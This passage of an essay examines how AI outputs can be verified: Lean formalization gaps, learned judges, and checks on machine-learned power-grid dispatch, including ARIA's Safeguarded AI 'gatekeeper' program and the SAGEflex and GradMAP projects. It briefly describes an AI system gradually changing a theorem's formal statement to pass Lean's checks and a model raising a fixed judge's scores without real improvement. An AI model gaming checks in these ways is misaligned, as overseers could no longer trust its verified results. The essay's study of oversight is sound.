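Eigner and colleagues separate these questions by distinguishing the claim (what the author means), the artifact (the formal version that the tool checks) and the verdict (the tool's result). A proof assistant makes the step from artifact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't check the step from claim to artifact, where small errors can enter. Eigner and colleagues cite work by Bastounis and colleagues on a Lean version of a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, in which one estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had m + 4. Lean also defines the smallest value of an empty set of real numbers as zero, so an object that doesn't exist can look well defined. Bastounis and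 colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository, and about 42% of their main results have Lean versions. No group of referees could read all the manuscripts in a reasonable time, so people would have to concentrate on the statements of the results.

Checking a dispatch is easier than checking a formal proof in one respect. Every theorem needs its own formal statement, and if an AI system writes it, repeated revisions to pass Lean's checks can gradually change its meaning. In dispatch, engineers write the constraints once and reuse them for every five-minute run. The proxy only proposes values for the variables, so it cannot alter a line limit or drop a constraint.

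In another respect, the operator's task is harder, because the description of a grid can become wrong within minutes when a line trips, whereas a correct formal statement of a theorem stays correct. But the operator can check the description by comparing calculated flows with metered ones, and mathematicians have no such measurement for checking a definition.

### Where only people or other models can judge

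Much of what people ask of language models has no ground truth. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) studied two such cases, short stories and health answers. A model trained against a judge with a fixed list of criteria learned to score steadily higher with that judge, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Training worked better when the judge compared pairs of answers and new criteria were added over time. Human readers then preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. An imperfect judge can therefore improve a model, but it doesn't let a reader verify that any particular story or piece of health advice is good.

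Learned judges have trouble even with plain facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught language models invented facts and later replaced some of the answers. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify a statement, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Similarly, after a line outage, a classifier trained to judge dispatches may still accept ones that were safe only on the old network. A flow calculation avoids this problem if its PTDF matrix has been updated for the outage.

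Grid dispatch lies between these cases, and linear economic dispatch is much closer to mathematics. Its constraints and costs are explicit, so arithmetic can show whether a dispatch is feasible, and duality gives an upper bound on how much more it costs than the cheapest one. But operators must decide in advance how much reserve to hold, which outages to prepare for, and how heavily to penalize an overload. No calculation can show that these choices are right, and the check takes them as given. Problems with AC networks or on/off decisions are further from mathematics in practice, because a valid bound can be too loose to show whether a dispatch is good enough.

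### Safeguarded AI and SAGEflex

The most direct attempt to bring this pattern to power systems came from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its Safeguarded AI program has £59 million and began in 2024. Shortly after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, its director at the time made the case for using it on grids. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, proposed these steps:

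1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and its safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage.
2. An AI system produces a specialized application for that grid and a proof that it will meet the requirements under all the conditions in the model.
3. A separate proof checker verifies the proof before anyone uses the application.
4. Monitoring during operation tests whether the real grid still matches the model.

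This is more ambitious than checking each dispatch, because the proof has to cover every condition in advance. Verifying even a single cost gap this way for a trained model is already difficult on a 1,354-bus grid, and Dalrymple wanted guarantees about a whole system's behavior. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's May 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to find a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She suggests training a second network to find a certificate that a small checker can verify. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like stored energy. If its value keeps falling until the system reaches its normal state, the system is stable. Such a certificate would cover the seconds after a disturbance, which steady-state feasibility checks leave out.

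ARIA funded SAGEflex, an Oxford power-system project on electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, which are too numerous for an operator to dispatch centrally. The project ran from February 27, 2025 to May 26, 2026. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, each device instead acts on its own learned policy. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, operators and companies haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The project aimed to build a set of test problems and a software platform, then extend the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper" workflow, in which AI may act only after passing a check. According to the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), the hope was to give operators the confidence to use such systems.

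PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists two key outputs. One uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power of AI data centers so that they help stabilize the grid's frequency. The other is a training method that Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested in *GradMAP* with 1,000 homes on a 123-bus local network. In each home, a policy that uses only local information controls one device. During training, an AC power-flow model calculates the network violations the policies jointly cause and how each policy should change to reduce them. Training took less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and in new test cases the policies' costs and violations were among the lowest of the methods compared.

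Neither output is a gatekeeper. GradMAP makes violations smaller, but low violations in test cases are the same kind of evidence as a measured average gap. Its design also makes each decision hard to check, because network limits depend on all the homes together. A device's own limits don't need this check, since a full battery stops charging whatever its policy requests. But if two homes share a cable that can carry 8 kW and each draws 5 kW, both can pass a check of their own equipment while the cable is overloaded. A gatekeeper would need both requests before the devices act, which requires the communication that GradMAP avoids. It could instead allow each home 4 kW, but this would waste capacity whenever only one of them needs power. The remaining option is to prove in advance that the policies never overload the cable.

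ARIA has since moved away from grids. In late 2025 it canceled the part of the program that would have trained specialized AI systems, because general models were improving faster than expected and Dalrymple thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. It redirected the £18 million for that work to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as grids and made cybersecurity its main application, although existing projects could finish. Ammann took over as director.

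In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed that many of the theory teams were still at work and that funding was open for cybersecurity. The program is due to end in late 2027. Ammann's thesis still lists energy dispatch among many possible applications. Grids might also benefit from a formally verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested to protect the internet connections that power systems now use. ARIA's reasons for the change were the pace of AI and the declining chance of an international agreement on gatekeepers, which have little bearing on whether the idea would work for dispatch. The closest thing to a working gatekeeper for a large grid is still the much narrower duality-gap test that Klamkin and colleagues developed for economic dispatch.

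### Objections to trust by verification

An output can correctly pass a check whose specification is wrong. Ammann expects this risk to matter more as machines do more of the proving, because trust then rests mainly on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review. Dispatch has only a few kinds of constraint to review, but a large grid has thousands of line limits, and a missing one is easy to overlook.

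Eigner and colleagues recommend changing one item in the problem and rerunning the check. If the result stays the same when it should change, the check wasn't using that item. An operator could apply this to dispatch by lowering each line's limit to just below its calculated flow and seeing whether the dispatch now fails. Doing this for all 16,049 branches of the Pegase grid should take only minutes. It would reveal every limit that the check ignores, but not a limit with the wrong value.

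Eigner and colleagues also split an ambiguous claim into its possible readings and check each one. In their example, one reading was true and the other false. In dispatch, "feasible" has two readings, depending on whether line limits are soft or hard. The dispatch of 110 MW and 40 MW passes with soft limits but fails with hard ones, so an operator should ask for both results.

Another objection is that checking an answer may demand as much skill as producing it. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes this point about university mathematics, where a student can easily check some AI output but needs nearly as much competence to check other output as to produce it. For linear dispatch, running the check takes no skill and little computing. The engineer who writes the checker must understand the constraints as well as someone writing a solver would, but the checker only has to be written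 once. The objection is stronger for AC networks and unit commitment, where proving that a dispatch is nearly the cheapest can take as much computing as finding it.

Osano also worries that students who delegate work too early never learn to check it. Control room engineers could face a similar problem, because if the fallback solver runs only a few times in ten thousand cases, they get little practice in dealing with its failures, which are likely to come in the most difficult hours. For a five-minute market, the operator can keep running the solver every time, since it solves ordinary economic dispatch in about a second. In a large study, engineers could run the solver on a random 1% of the accepted cases. This would also let them estimate how far the accepted dispatches are from the optimum, but it would cut the largest possible speedup on the Pegase grid from about 1,100 to about 90.

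The hardest objection to answer is that people come to rely on whatever is easy to check. Osano argues that universities tested procedure for decades because it was easy to grade, although they cared about understanding. A tolerance can turn into a target in the same way. The hinge loss of Klamkin and colleagues does not penalize any gap below 1%. On a grid with an hourly cost of $1 million, a constant excess of 1% would come to about $88 million a year. The duality gap is at least a number rather than just a pass or fail, so an operator can track its average and tighten the tolerance if the average rises.

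The check doesn't help with properties it leaves out, such as stability or the accuracy of prices. Control room staff who see violations and cost gaps on every screen may gradually pay less attention to these properties. Some are too slow to check for every dispatch, but the operator could simulate short circuits for a random sample of accepted dispatches each day and report the failures next to the gaps.
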